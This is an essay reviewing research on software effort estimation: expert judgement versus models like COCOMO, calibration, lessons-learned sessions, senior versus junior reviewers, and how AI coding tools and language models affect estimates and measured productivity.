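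A manager who learns from a project's actual results will probably draw the wrong lesson. She records that a system of 24,400 instructions takes 2,200 person-days and uses that figure to estimate the next one. Her team uses all the time allowed, so the estimate looks right and she becomes more confident in it. A low estimate can also mislead her. If she estimates 1,305 person-days and the project takes 2,588, she may decide that such systems need that much work, although part of the overrun came from hiring too few people at first.

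Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who had a much worse form of the same problem. He often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them, and his predictions kept coming true.

Managers get little warning during a project either. Programmers find it hard to say what fraction of a program they have finished, so early on they tend to report the fraction of the budget they have spent. After 45 of 100 budgeted hours, they report the work as 45% complete, whatever its real state. Reported progress follows the plan until about 80 or 90%, then almost stops. By the time the manager learns that the estimate was wrong, she has made most of the decisions that depended on it.

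All these figures come from simulations of one project. The model closely reproduced the course of the real project at NASA, which was not one of the five organisations the model was based on. But the model assumes that work tends to fill the time available, so the simulations cannot show how strong that tendency is in real teams.

If teams have a strong tendency to use whatever time they are given, calibrating a formula to a company's past projects also fits it to any waste in those projects. The tendency makes a reviewer's record harder to interpret too. Suppose she raises the COCOMO estimate of 91 person-months to 115 and the project takes 114. She may have known something that the formula left out, or the team may have used the extra time because it was available.

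### Writing down the lessons

A natural remedy is to make people think about what went wrong after each job. Norwegian researchers tested this in a randomised experiment, probably with the same twenty professionals whose track records Jørgensen, Faugli and Gruschke examined. The five tasks were all changes to one small web system. Ten of the developers, chosen at random, held a lessons-learned session after every task. They saw how far off their estimates had been, and spent at least 30 minutes writing down the reasons and what they would do differently. The other ten went straight on to the next task.

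The sessions made no difference to accuracy. Across the second to fifth tasks, the median error was 50% with them and 49% without. Both groups improved, from median errors of 60–70% on the first task to about 30% on the last, so a company that held such sessions for everyone might well have credited them with the improvement. Some of the improvement may have come from easier tasks, but the developers were also getting to know the system. With only ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

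The developers took the sessions seriously, writing about 1,000 words each. They sensibly concluded that they should allow more time for testing, read the specification more carefully and expect unexpected problems. Some acted on these conclusions, for example by spending longer on the next estimate. But those who held the sessions also swung somewhat more between estimating too high and too low, which may have cancelled out the benefit. The researchers call their evidence for this weak.

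The sessions also didn't help people judge how uncertain their estimates were. Both groups remained strongly overconfident about the chance that the actual effort would fall within 10% of their estimate, or within two wider ranges. One developer put the probability for the narrowest range at about 50% on each of the first three tasks, and the actual effort fell outside it every time. Developers with similar results typically changed their probability little or not at all, and wrote about how to estimate more accurately next time. None of the lessons they wrote down included a practical change in how they judged uncertainty.

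A follow-up study suggests that the problem was partly that the developers were judging their own work. The researchers gave each of 83 other professionals one original developer's record and asked how likely that developer's next estimates were to be right. For the narrowest range on the fourth task, the developers' average confidence in their own estimates was 79% higher than their success rate, while the outsiders' confidence was 14% lower than that rate. On the fifth task both groups were too confident, the developers by 175% and the outsiders by 71%. The outsiders were attending a seminar on estimation, which may have made them more wary than most professionals.

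This is fairly encouraging for reviewers, who usually judge numbers that somebody else produced. A reviewer with a record of past errors may see better than the estimator how far to trust the next estimate. However, the outsiders only said how sure they were and were not asked to correct the hours. All the estimates also came from people, so the follow-up does not show how well the outsiders would have judged a model's figures.

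### Judging one's own working time

Even on small tasks with quick results, people can misjudge their own working time. The clearest evidence comes from an early 2025 trial of AI tools by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task.

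The developers forecast that AI would cut their working time by 24%. After the trial, they believed it had cut that time by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, though even the low end is far from a 20% saving. Outside economists and machine-learning specialists also guessed wrong, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

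These developers had plenty of domain expertise and had themselves reported the working times used in the analysis, yet they did not notice the slowdown those times showed. This was probably largely because the causes were hard to separate. A developer did each task only once, with AI or without it, and so could not compare both times for the same work. To notice a 19% difference, she would have had to compare the averages for about 15 tasks of varying difficulty. *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that one participant, Philipp Burckhardt, wrote afterwards that AI may have helped him less than he expected or even hampered him. Even then, he said that he would like to believe his productivity had not suffered.

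The slowdown result is out of date, because it came from tools such as the code editor Cursor with the language models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and AI has improved greatly since. METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

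Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest users tended to stay out of the experiment. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take AI two hours and him twenty. The experiment therefore lost the people and tasks that AI would have helped most, and the true time saving was probably larger than the measured one. In February, METR thought AI tools probably sped developers up more than they had in early 2025.

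Later estimates are higher. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated from the amount of code Anthropic's staff were producing that coding agents alone had more than doubled its researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree. A developer who says today that AI halves her working time may therefore be right. The early trial is still a reason to check her figure against recorded times, but no longer to assume that she is exaggerating.

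Checking estimates has become harder, though. Some developers in the later experiment worked on something else while an AI agent worked on a task, and they found it difficult to say how long that task had taken. Without a reliable figure for the actual time, they cannot tell how accurate the estimate was, even if the task is finished quickly.

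## Experts and models compared when each works alone

If long experience improves judgement so unreliably, a company might do better to use a formula alone. In most fields where researchers have compared formulas with experts, the formulas have done better. The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered twenty comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* and found that statistical formulas usually predicted better than clinicians. By 1986 he counted nearly ninety comparisons, on subjects from football results to liver disease, and Jørgensen quotes him as finding barely half a dozen that favoured the clinician even weakly.

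Meehl, Dawes and Faust later gave two main reasons why formulas tend to predict better than experts. First, a formula always produces the same answer from the same inputs, whereas a manager who estimates a project on Monday and again on Friday may give 80 person-months and then 100, even though the project hasn't changed. Second, a formula can give each fact the weight that past results support. People find it hard to tell which facts matter, partly because they get poor feedback. A manager who once had a dreadful client, for example, may allow a great deal for difficult clients and too little for the size of the system.

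Jørgensen doubts that this fully applies to software. Formulas depend on stable relationships, and programming tools and methods change every few years, whereas a liver works much the same way from one decade to the next. Dawes, Faust and Meehl also held that the expert and the formula must have the same information for a comparison to be fair. In a software company, the expert has usually read the requirements and talked to the client, while the formula gets a few numbers.

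### Sixteen software studies

In a 2007 review, Jørgensen found sixteen studies that compared expert and model estimates of software effort. The experts were more accurate on average in ten studies and the models in six. He concluded that the evidence supports neither replacing experts with models nor giving up on models.

The score of ten to six overstates the experts' lead, because a study with 14 estimates counts as much as one with 140. Jørgensen weighted the twelve studies that reported MAPE by their number of observations and found an average error of 99% for experts and 107% for models. Without the experiment on the five managers, the average was 78% for both.

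Of the six field studies, which examined estimates for real projects, three favored experts and three favored models, and none found a large difference. These studies have their own weakness, because estimators could often choose when to use a model. Grimstad and Jørgensen studied 18 projects in which the model's average error was 7% and the experts' was 18%. But estimators seldom used the model early in a project, and never when they had no experience of similar work, so the experts' estimates covered harder cases. Among projects where the estimator had some relevant experience, the model's average error was 7% and the experts' was 10%. No other field study in the review made this correction, so the even split may slightly understate how well experts perform relative to models.

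Models may be most useful for avoiding very large errors. In a survey of 597 Dutch companies, none of the 21 very large projects at companies that used models overran by more than 100%, compared with 9.5% of such projects at companies that did not. This could easily be luck, because if the true rate were 9.5% in both groups, a set of 21 projects would still contain no such overrun about one time in eight. On projects that were large but not very large, the companies without models did better, finishing half of them within 10% of the estimate, compared with 28% for companies that used models. However, models also avoided large errors at the company with the dedicated function-point team, where every error above 30% came from expert judgement. Jørgensen considers the evidence weak but the idea plausible, because formulas are less prone to wishful thinking.

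If users adjusted a model's inputs until the answer felt right, its estimates would partly reflect expert judgement. In eight studies the users had little or no chance to do this, and the experts still outperformed the models in five. The experts also outperformed the models in five of the eight studies in which researchers tested models of their own.

The average also matters less to a company than the particular expert or model it picks. In seven of the eight studies that allow the comparison, the best model was more accurate than the average expert. Only two studies reported separate results for the best and worst experts. In both, every model was less accurate than the best expert and more accurate than the worst. But a company has to choose before it knows the results. MacDonell and Shepperd, whose study is one of the sixteen, looked for rules that would pick the most accurate method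 for each task and found none.

### Calibration

Jørgensen then looked at when experts and models each did well. This seemed to depend on how closely the model fitted the organisation using it and whether the experts had information that the model did not include.

He sorted the models into three levels of calibration. At the low level, people use the formula as published, with standard adjustments such as adding 20% for an unfamiliar development method. At the medium level, they put in their own organisation's productivity rate. At the high level, they derive the whole model from their own past projects or from very similar ones.

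| Condition | Experts more accurate | Model more accurate | Mixed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low calibration | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium calibration | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| High calibration | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Experts and model had the same information | 3 | 1 | – |
| Experts had more information | 7 | 5 | – |

The numbers are counts of studies, and a study that tested several models can appear in more than one calibration row. Two studies have a different calibration level in Jørgensen's appendix than in his table, so the exact counts are uncertain. With either set of levels, models with low calibration did worst against the experts.

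Studies that tested several models on the same projects are better evidence. Atkinson and Shepperd compared estimates for 21 projects at one company. The experts' average error was 39%. An uncalibrated function-point model had an error of 99%, while three models built from the company's own projects had errors of 8%, 50% and 68%. In Niessink and van Vliet's study of 140 maintenance projects, a model built from the company's projects again had the lowest error, at 40%, followed by the experts at 57% and a less closely fitted function-point model at 71%.

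The calibrated models had advantages over the experts in both studies. They could use data from projects that finished after the one being estimated, which no expert could have had at the time. Atkinson and Shepperd's models also used the finished size of the software, and the tool in the other study tried several versions and reported only the most accurate. Even a calibrated model can be less accurate than experts. In a study of 145 maintenance projects by Kitchenham, Pfleeger and colleagues, a calibrated function-point model had an error of 44%, compared with 25% for the experts.

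The calculation can be very simple. Suppose a company's finished projects took, on average, two thirds of the effort that basic COCOMO estimated for them. The company can lower the coefficient from 2.4 to 1.6, which reduces the estimate for the system of 32 thousand lines from 91 person-months to about 61. This adjustment is only worth making if the next project resembles the old ones.

### What the expert knows and the model does not

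Contextual information appears to make experts' estimates much more accurate. Their MAPE averaged 157% in the four studies where they had only the model's inputs, compared with 36% in eight studies where they had more information.

The two groups of studies are hard to compare, though. The first group were laboratory experiments in which people estimated from a list of project attributes, a format few of them had used before. Most of the second group used real estimates by people who worked at the company, which could influence how much effort the project then used. Jørgensen notes that the projects may also have differed in difficulty.

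Both averages depend heavily on single cases. The 157% average falls to about 106% without the manager from military software. The 36% average excludes the Dutch experiment, in which 14 project leaders had a requirements document but on average estimated more than three times the actual effort. Including them would raise the average to about 60%.

The models never had the experts' extra information, but their average error also falls. On the figures in Jørgensen's appendix, it drops from roughly 225% in the first group of studies to about 30% in the seven studies of the second group that give usable numbers. The experts' average in those seven studies is also about 30%. Better calibration explains part of the models' improvement, but easier projects probably explain some of it, and easier projects would have helped the experts too. Contextual information may well be valuable, but its effect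 is much smaller than the drop from 157% to 36% suggests.

Experts won three of the four studies in which both sides had the same information, but these wins are weak evidence of expert skill. One is the experiment with the five managers, and another tested only the most accurate of the five. The third used 25 students, some of whom made elementary mistakes, such as doubling a project's total hours because two people had worked on it. The students' average error was 56%, better than most of the models but worse than the best one, at 46%. The most accurate method, at 39%, had the students choose the most similar past projects and a formula calculate the estimate from them. This fits Meehl's argument quite well, since the method combined the students' knowledge with the formula's consistency.

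The contextual information most likely to justify overruling a model is what Meehl called a "broken leg" cue, a rare and specific fact that clearly changes the outcome but comes up too seldom in past data for a formula to include it. For example, a formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema this Friday because he goes nearly every week. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore that prediction.

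In software, the cue might be that the lead developer is about to leave. COCOMO II, the 2000 version of the model, has a rating for staff turnover. But if one person leaves a team of seven during a 14-month project, turnover is about 12% a year, which COCOMO II treats as normal, so the estimate stays the same. A reviewer may know that this developer is the only one who understands the payment code, and that a replacement will need three months to learn it. She then has good reason to raise the estimate and can explain why.

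Extra information can also make estimates worse. Jørgensen cites forecasting research in which judgement beat statistical models when conditions were changing or the experts had a lot of relevant information, but other research in which irrelevant information gave models the advantage. For example, a reviewer may know that the lead developer is leaving, which will slow the work, but may also be influenced by the client's hope for a low price, which won't speed it up.

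### Jørgensen and Boehm

In *Software Development Effort Estimation* (2009), Jørgensen and Boehm took opposite sides in a debate over whether companies should invest in better judgement or better models. In practice, both favour combining the two.

Jørgensen argued for expert judgement because, after forty years and more than a thousand studies and reports, formal models were still no more accurate than experts, most of whom had used simple, unstructured methods. Only 15% of journal papers on effort estimation had examined judgement, so it probably had more room to improve, for instance through checklists and structured group discussion. He also thought that models could never take account of the most specific facts, such as a serious conflict between a project leader and his best programmer.

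Boehm answered that COCOMO's capability ratings apply to the team as a whole and include how well its members communicate and cooperate, so a manager could account for the conflict in those ratings. Jørgensen had already argued that if somebody has to judge how much the conflict will matter and enter that as a rating, the model's estimate depends on the same kind of judgement it was supposed to replace.

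Boehm had a better reply about pressure. A model's estimate does not fall just because a client or a sales manager is unhappy. Somebody has to change the size or a rating, and that change is on record. Jørgensen rightly objected that the inputs are open to pressure too. But a manager who understates the size leaves a figure that others can question, which she may not do if she simply lowers her own estimate.

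Boehm and Jørgensen also disagreed about whether the tests had been fair to models. Boehm pointed out that companies count lines of code and working hours in different ways, and in one evaluation he had seen, this produced a threefold discrepancy with COCOMO's own definitions. Many evaluators also lacked the ratings for the intermediate version and could test only basic COCOMO, which came within a factor of 1.3 of the actual effort for 29% of the projects in Boehm's database, compared with 78% for the intermediate version. But Boehm had built the model from those same 63 projects, and a formula with 15 more ratings will nearly always fit its own data better, even if it doesn't predict new projects better. Jørgensen answered that if a model needs so much care in counting and rating, the company has to pay for it and could spend the money on its estimators instead.

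Boehm eventually gave up his hope that regular recalibration would make models and people ever more accurate, because he came to think that the software field changes too fast.

### The case for an old formula

Menzies, Yang and colleagues (2016) defend models more strongly in *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation*. The paper describes the complaint that led Boehm, one of its five co-authors, to develop COCOMO. In 1976 a general manager at the aerospace company TRW told Boehm that he had just signed several software proposals for more than $50 million each. The figures were the consensus of the best experts available, but nobody could give the manager a good reason why the cost was $50 million rather than $30 million or $100 million.

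Menzies and colleagues tested COCOMO II against newer methods on four collections of 17 to 93 projects each. They held out one project at a time, let the newer methods learn from the rest, and compared each method's estimate with the project's actual effort. COCOMO II kept its settings from the year 2000. The researchers expressed each error as a percentage of the error from guessing the effort of another project picked at random.

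No other method did reliably better than COCOMO II or a lightly recalibrated version of it. On 17 NASA projects completed up to 2010, COCOMO II's median error was 34% of the error from a crude guess. The figure was 46% for a method that splits past projects into ever smaller groups, 49% for one that copies the most similar past project, and 90% for a form of linear regression. With so few projects, only the difference between COCOMO II and linear regression was statistically clear. But the model's settings were not based on any of the 17 projects, and they still worked up to a decade later.

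This seems to conflict with Jørgensen's finding that uncalibrated models do badly. The likely explanation is that COCOMO II had been developed partly from aerospace projects. Jørgensen's review contains a similar case, in which an uncalibrated model beat the experts by 23% to 34%, probably because its builders had used projects much like the ones in the test. Models seem to do best on projects like those used to build them, as people do on familiar work.

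The main weakness of the case against expert judgement is that no experts took part in these tests. The researchers showed that an old formula performs about as well as newer ones, but relied on other people's studies to argue against expert judgement. Some of those arguments are good. A model gives an answer in seconds, while one expert-based exercise they describe took 40 people three sessions of three hours each, or 48 working days in total. But speed doesn't help if the inputs are wrong, and COCOMO II needs 23 inputs. The researchers calculate that, for a given number of lines of code, the other inputs could in theory change the estimate by a factor of more than 800. They use this to show that size alone is a poor basis for an estimate, but it also means that whoever chooses those inputs has enormous influence over the result.

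### Language models and the requirements

In 2007 Jørgensen described the written requirements and what clients say in meetings as the most important input to an estimate, and thought it hardly practical to give them to a model. A language model can process both if the meetings were recorded. This could remove much of the information advantage that experts have over models, although a language model would still lack information that nobody has written down, such as the fact that the lead developer is leaving.

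So far, researchers have mostly tested this with story points, and the results are modest. The best language model that Shetty and colleagues tried without examples, DeepSeek-V3.2, put pairs of work items in the same order as the developers 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two lightweight models ordered the items slightly better than conventional models did, but their scores matched the developers' numbers less well. Like uncalibrated COCOMO, they ordered items reasonably well but used the wrong scale. Examples from the project worked as a small calibration, and they helped DeepSeek more when they covered the project's range of scores than when they showed only its most common ones.

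Maha, Rahman and Roy (2026), in *Agile Story-Point Estimation*, tried estimating by a form of analogy. For each new task in 23 open-source projects, their program found two to four similar past tasks and gave them, with their scores, to a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. The resulting estimates were not statistically better than those of four older methods. A model that small is weak by today's standards, but a stronger one would also have to deal with similar tasks whose scores vary widely. For a task that updated a software library, for example, the program found three earlier updates of the same library, which developers had scored 8, 3 and 1.

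Bui, Dam and Hoda (2025), in *An LLM-based multi-agent framework for agile effort estimation*, had more success. Their language-model agents join a team's estimation meeting, explain their scores, and revise them after hearing from the others. The agents beat earlier methods in most comparisons, and developers who worked with them liked the experience. But the researchers too judged accuracy by how closely the agents' scores matched people's scores.

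Derek Jones, who writes about software data, argued in May 2026 in Shape of Code's *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research* that studies scoring models against human estimates measure how well a model imitates people, whereas a client wants to know how long the work will take. Human estimates are often wrong. By his figures for tasks of a few hours, about a third are accurate, two thirds are within a factor of two and 95% are within a factor of four. A model that predicted the actual hours better than people do would therefore score worse than one that reproduced the human estimates, errors included.

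Jones also thinks language models are very unlikely to give meaningful estimates, because there is far too little data to train them on. He says the training data would have to include a detailed description of each task, the program's source code before the work began, the time the work actually took, and a summary of the developers' skills. He lists public datasets with some of these but none with all four. This argument is less convincing than his objection to the tests, because language models can do many things they were not specially trained to do, and the story-point studies cannot show whether estimating hours is one of them.

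Some indirect evidence suggests that AI models carry information about human working time. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimated each task's difficulty from which AI models had succeeded at it, without using the task descriptions. They compared these estimates with the time that people with relevant knowledge needed for 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. Difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.3 times as many minutes.

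This study at least deals with time rather than story points, but the tasks were self-contained and the people were new to them, unlike a developer who has worked on the same system for years. The method is also of little use for budgeting, because several AI models must attempt the task before anyone can estimate it. None of these studies compares how well a language model and an experienced estimator predict the hours that real project work took, so it is unclear which would do better.

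### When the tools change the work

AI coding tools create a problem for both calibrated formulas and expert memory, because both draw on past projects that developers completed mostly without these tools. El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, argues that COCOMO II, function points and story points all assume that human labour determines the cost. When AI agents write much of the code, people spend more time planning, checking and correcting, and the company also pays for the agents' computing. He proposes a model that adds these costs together, but has not yet set its parameter values or tested it on real projects.

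In *Hybrid intelligence effort for software effort estimation in LLM assisted development* (2026), Alaswad, Poovammal and colleagues report a controlled experiment in which 22 developers worked on 110 real tasks with three language models. They use the term Hybrid Intelligence Effort for the model's work combined with the human work of supervising it. Checking and correcting the model's output affected total effort more than the software's characteristics did.

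Story points still explained part of the effort. Adding the measures of supervision apparently raised the explained share of the variation from about 72% to 80%, which is a useful gain but suggests that the older measures still had value. The supervision measures may be hard to use in an estimate made beforehand, because nobody knows how much correction a task will need until the work is under way.

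Records from Kultrix, a small product studio in Lviv, show how quickly typical task times can shift. *Task implementation time with/without LLM access* (Jones, Shape of Code, November 2026) analyses 4,271 of these records, dating from March 2025 to October 2026. The person doing the task had access to a language model in about half of them. Tasks with access took half an hour less than those without, compared with an overall average of 5.6 hours.

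That is a saving of about 9%. The true effect of using a model is probably larger, because some people with access may not have used it. But the figure could also be misleading, because access was not randomly assigned and the tasks may have differed in ways the records don't show. Jones also could not adjust for differences between individual developers.

More important for calibration, the average changed as newer models arrived. Since the end of July 2026, most tasks have taken more than seven hours. A planner using the overall average of 5.6 hours would have underestimated most of these recent tasks by at least a fifth. In May, Jones had predicted that developers would put more functionality into each task until it again filled a familiar round number of hours, which may explain why tasks got longer while the tools were saving time. If that happened at Kultrix, "a day's work" now means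 more software than it used to. A change in the mix of projects could also have made tasks longer.

The Kultrix estimates were also unusually accurate for such short tasks. The studio's head, Oleksandr Padura, thinks this is because his team uses a coding agent to build a cheap clickable prototype, which the client checks before the real work starts. This makes sense because the prototype clears up misunderstandings and gives the developers a better idea of the work involved. If he is right, AI tools can make past experience less valuable and new contextual information easier to get.

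Recalibrating a formula for these tools takes more than lowering one coefficient. For example, an old formula might put two systems at 90 person-months each, where the first needs 60 months of coding and 30 of other work, and the second needs 30 of coding and 60 of other work. If agents cut the coding by two thirds but each project needs 10 extra months of checking, the first now takes 60 person-months and the second 80, so no single correction to the old estimate fits both. The data may also go out of date before there is enough of it, since Kultrix's developers used five successive language models in the period the records cover, and a single 14-month project could span most of them.

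An expert can adapt faster than a formula in one respect, because she can notice after a few weeks that coding has sped up and checking has not. But she may not know by how much, and the project totals she remembers are as old as the formula's data. The developer who recalled that a similar game engine took 350 person-months had better grounds than the banking manager for changing the model's estimate. If the team built that engine before it had coding agents, the developer also needs to remember how many of the 350 person-months went into writing code.

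## Adjusting a model's estimate: results for senior and junior staff

A manager's change to a model's estimate helps only if it brings the estimate closer to the actual effort. Only four of the sixteen studies in Jørgensen's 2007 review tested estimates that combined a person's judgement with a model's output, and only one of those compared senior and junior staff.

### Sixty-eight professionals and two models

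In that study, Myrtveit and Stensrud (1999), in *A controlled experiment to assess the benefits of estimating*, used data on 48 completed industrial projects. All involved commercial off-the-shelf software, meaning packages that a company buys and adapts instead of writing its own. By Jørgensen's account, each of 68 professionals received one project at random and estimated it three times:

1. using data on the other 47 projects, without a model
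2. using the estimate from an analogy model as well
3. using the estimate from a regression model as well

The analogy model was ANGEL, a program that Martin Shepperd and Chris Schofield had described in 1997. Shepperd (2025), in *Estimating software project effort using analogies*, explains that ANGEL treats each project as a point whose coordinates are the project's features, and bases its estimate on the nearest completed projects, typically two to five. The regression model instead fitted one formula to all 47 projects. Both models were well calibrated because they learned from projects of the same kind.

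| Source of the estimate | MAPE |
|---|---|
| Professionals without a model | 243% |
| Analogy model alone | 154% |
| Professionals with the analogy model | 126% |
| Regression model alone | 127% |
| Professionals with the regression model | 136% |

The professionals' average error fell by almost half when they had either model's estimate. Yet on average they believed the models had not helped them. Some may have distrusted algorithms in general, but each had estimated only one project, which gave them very little evidence to judge by.

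The professionals improved on the analogy model, reducing the average error from 154% to 126%, but did slightly worse than the regression model alone. Jørgensen has summarised this result in two ways. His earlier review, *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, reports that the models did as well as the combination or better, which fits the result for the regression model. In 2007 he wrote that combining judgement with the models was more accurate than using either alone, which fits the result for the analogy model.

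The analogy model was less accurate, so it left people more room to improve its estimates. Those estimates may also be easier to correct, because a reviewer who can see which past projects the program matched may notice a poor match. A regression formula gives her nothing so concrete to check. Shepperd recalls that he and Schofield expected users to accept analogies more readily because they resemble the way people solve problems.

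The fixed order of the three estimates makes the comparison less certain. The professionals had already estimated the project twice and seen ANGEL's figure when they saw the regression model's estimate. Their last estimate may therefore reflect both models' estimates and their own earlier ones, perhaps through anchoring. Some of the improvement between the first and second estimates could also have come from a second look at the same data. A second look alone seems unlikely to have halved the error, but a control group that estimated three times without a model would have shown whether it could.

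The ranking of the two models is also uncertain. Shepperd and Schofield found analogy at least as accurate as regression on all nine of their datasets, but Myrtveit and Stensrud tried to replicate such results and could not. They attributed the disagreement to differences in the data, the analysis and the use of human subjects, and concluded that neither their findings nor the earlier ones were robust enough to generalize. In a later simulation study, *Reliability and Validity in Comparative Studies of Software Prediction Models*, Myrtveit, Stensrud and Shepperd concluded that the usual way of comparing models, with a single dataset and a single accuracy measure, is unreliable.

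### Who gained from the models

Without a model, the senior professionals had an average error of 94% and the juniors 321%. If these averages cover the same people as the overall figure of 243%, about 23 of the 68 were seniors and about 45 were juniors.

Jørgensen reports that the seniors were more accurate than the analogy model but not more accurate than the regression model. This looks odd because the regression model's average error was 127%. The most likely explanation is that the seniors happened to get easier projects, on which the regression model also did better than usual. The comparison might instead use adjusted figures, since Myrtveit and Stensrud reported some results in more than one form.

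If the seniors did get easier projects, the difference between 94% and 321% exaggerates the value of seniority. Suppose the regression model's error was 50% on the seniors' projects and therefore about 166% on the juniors'. Both groups' errors would then have been about twice the model's. That is an extreme case, and seniority probably did help, but the experiment would have measured its effect much better if seniors and juniors had estimated the same projects.

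Jørgensen's review does not give separate results for seniors and juniors once they had a model's estimate, so it is unclear which group improved more in proportion to its original error. The averages do show that the juniors' error must have fallen by more percentage points. With the analogy model, the average error for all 68 was 126%. Even if the seniors had made no errors, the juniors' average could not have been above about 190%, about 130 points below their unaided figure. The seniors' error started at 94%, so it could not have fallen by that much.

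It is still unknown whether the seniors gained anything. If their error stayed at 94%, the juniors' error must have fallen to about 142%. If both groups ended up at 126%, the model made the seniors less accurate. This is quite possible, because the model was less accurate than they were. A company that pays senior staff to review a model's estimates would most like to know the seniors' error when they adjust those estimates.

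Seniority was also different from domain expertise. Of the 68 professionals, 61 had estimated projects before, but only ten had estimated projects of this type. Even if all ten were seniors, more than half of the seniors had no such experience. The professionals received the projects as lists of numbers, probably without contextual information. Seniors therefore had little chance to use the kind of knowledge they might have in their own company, such as which clients change their minds or which developers are slow.

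MAPE adds to the uncertainty because a few very high estimates can dominate the average. If five of the 45 juniors had estimated fifteen times the actual effort, they would have added about 156 percentage points to the juniors' average. The gap between the typical junior and the typical senior may therefore have been much smaller than the gap between the averages. Shepperd now regrets using MAPE in 1997, when he and Schofield chose it mainly because other researchers used it.

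Even novices can sometimes improve on a good starting figure. In *A project effort estimation study*, Ohlsson, Wohlin and Regnell (1998) observed student teams that all built the same software and could see how much effort the previous year's teams had spent on it. Their own estimates had an average error of 15.8%, compared with 19.2% if they had copied the previous year's effort. Ohlsson, Wohlin and Regnell concluded that teams estimated best when they added their own thinking to past experience. However, the difference is small, and students can make their estimates accurate by working for as long as they planned. They also had a far better starting figure than most companies, since few companies build the same system every year.

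Long experience doesn't necessarily help people predict which jobs will go wrong. Jørgensen's earlier review includes a study in which researchers interviewed 54 software maintainers before and after maintenance tasks. A simple regression model predicted unexpected problems better than maintainers with long experience did. The study concerned risk rather than hours, but a reviewer needs to judge risk to decide which of a model's estimates to correct.

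### Judgement before the calculation

A reviewer can also apply her judgement to the inputs and let the formula calculate the estimate. This seems to have worked well at the company with the dedicated function-point team, where the team's average error was half that of expert judgement and far below that of the textbook method.

The earlier review makes this result look less impressive. Only five of the company's 26 projects used function points, and most of those five combined the function-point figure with a bottom-up estimate from experts. The low error may therefore be due as much to the second estimate as to skilful choice of inputs. With only five projects, chance could also explain why none had an error above 30%, although all the errors that large came from projects that relied on experts. Even if a quarter of all projects had such errors, five picked at random would include none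 of them about one time in four.

Still, function points leave plenty of room for judgement. The system in the introduction, with 20 inputs, 10 outputs and 8 internal files, scored 210 because the estimator rated everything as average. With the weights that Heemstra lists, it would score 156 if everything were simple and 310 if everything were complex. The 14 general characteristics can then multiply the score by 0.65 to 1.35, so the final count could be anywhere from 101 to 419. A reviewer who knows that each "simple" input has to pass through three old systems can rate it as complex, which raises the score.

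Jørgensen suspects that many of the model estimates in field studies were "expert adjusted", meaning that experts saw the model's output and changed it. If so, some of the evidence that models outperform experts is actually evidence that experts do better with a model.

Walkerden and Jeffery (1999), in *An Empirical Study of Analogy-based Software Effort Estimation*, separated the work done by people from the work done by a formula more clearly. They had data on 19 projects. Each of 25 students received 15 of these with their actual effort, chose the two most similar to a new project, and estimated its effort. Each student did this for two new projects. The researchers also used a formula to calculate the effort from the students' chosen matches, scaling it to the size of the new project. For example, if the matching project had 400 function points and took 2,000 hours, a new one with 500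 would get an estimate of 2,500 hours.

When the students chose the similar projects and a formula converted the matches into hours, the estimates were more accurate than the students' own and than any based on matches a program chose. So the students were good at recognising similar projects but lost accuracy when they converted the matches into hours themselves, partly through simple arithmetic mistakes. Experienced managers would probably not make those mistakes, so the formula might help them less.

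Myrtveit and Stensrud's experiment divided the work the opposite way, with the program choosing the matches and people adjusting its answer. The two experiments' error rates can't be compared because the projects were different. But Walkerden and Jeffery's result fits the one for Estor, the program that imitated an expert's reasoning and was less accurate than the expert, partly because it picked different past projects. Choosing the match may be a better use of a reviewer's knowledge than changing the final number.

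### Errors that people and models share

Combining two estimates does little good if both are wrong in the same direction. This happened in the experiment with 14 Dutch project leaders, which Kusters, van Genuchten and Heemstra published in 1990. Heemstra's article gives these averages, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Estimate | Effort in person-months | Duration in months |
|---|---|---|
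| Project leaders' first estimate | 28.4 (18.3) | 11.2 (3.7) |
| Before You Leap | 27.7 (14.0) | 8.5 (2.4) |
| Estimacs | 48.5 (13.9) | – |
| Project leaders' final estimate | 27.7 (12.8) | 12.1 (3.4) |
| Actual | 8 | 6 |

The average effort estimates were 28.4, 27.7 and 48.5, all at least three times the actual effort of about eight. A weighted average of these estimates cannot be lower than 27.7, so combining them could not bring the average close to the actual effort.

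The project leaders handled the tools sensibly in one respect, by largely disregarding Estimacs. A simple average of the three estimates would have been 34.9 person-months, further from the truth than their first estimate. Their final estimates also varied less than their first ones, but a manager who saw this closer agreement might have become more confident in a number that was still far too high.

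The project leaders raised their average estimate of the duration from 11.2 to 12.1 months, further from the actual six, even though Before You Leap's average was the closest at 8.5. Estimacs may have influenced them to go higher, but Heemstra gives no duration estimate for it.

The tools probably made errors similar to the leaders' because the leaders chose the inputs. They had three pages of text and 14 diagrams, and if they thought the system was bigger than it was, they would have entered too large a size in both tools. They had also written down their own estimates first, which Jørgensen notes may have affected how they used the tools. The average estimate from Before You Leap was 27.7, suspiciously close to their own average of 28.4. When a reviewer has chosen the inputs herself, the model's agreement with her is therefore weak evidence that her estimate is right.

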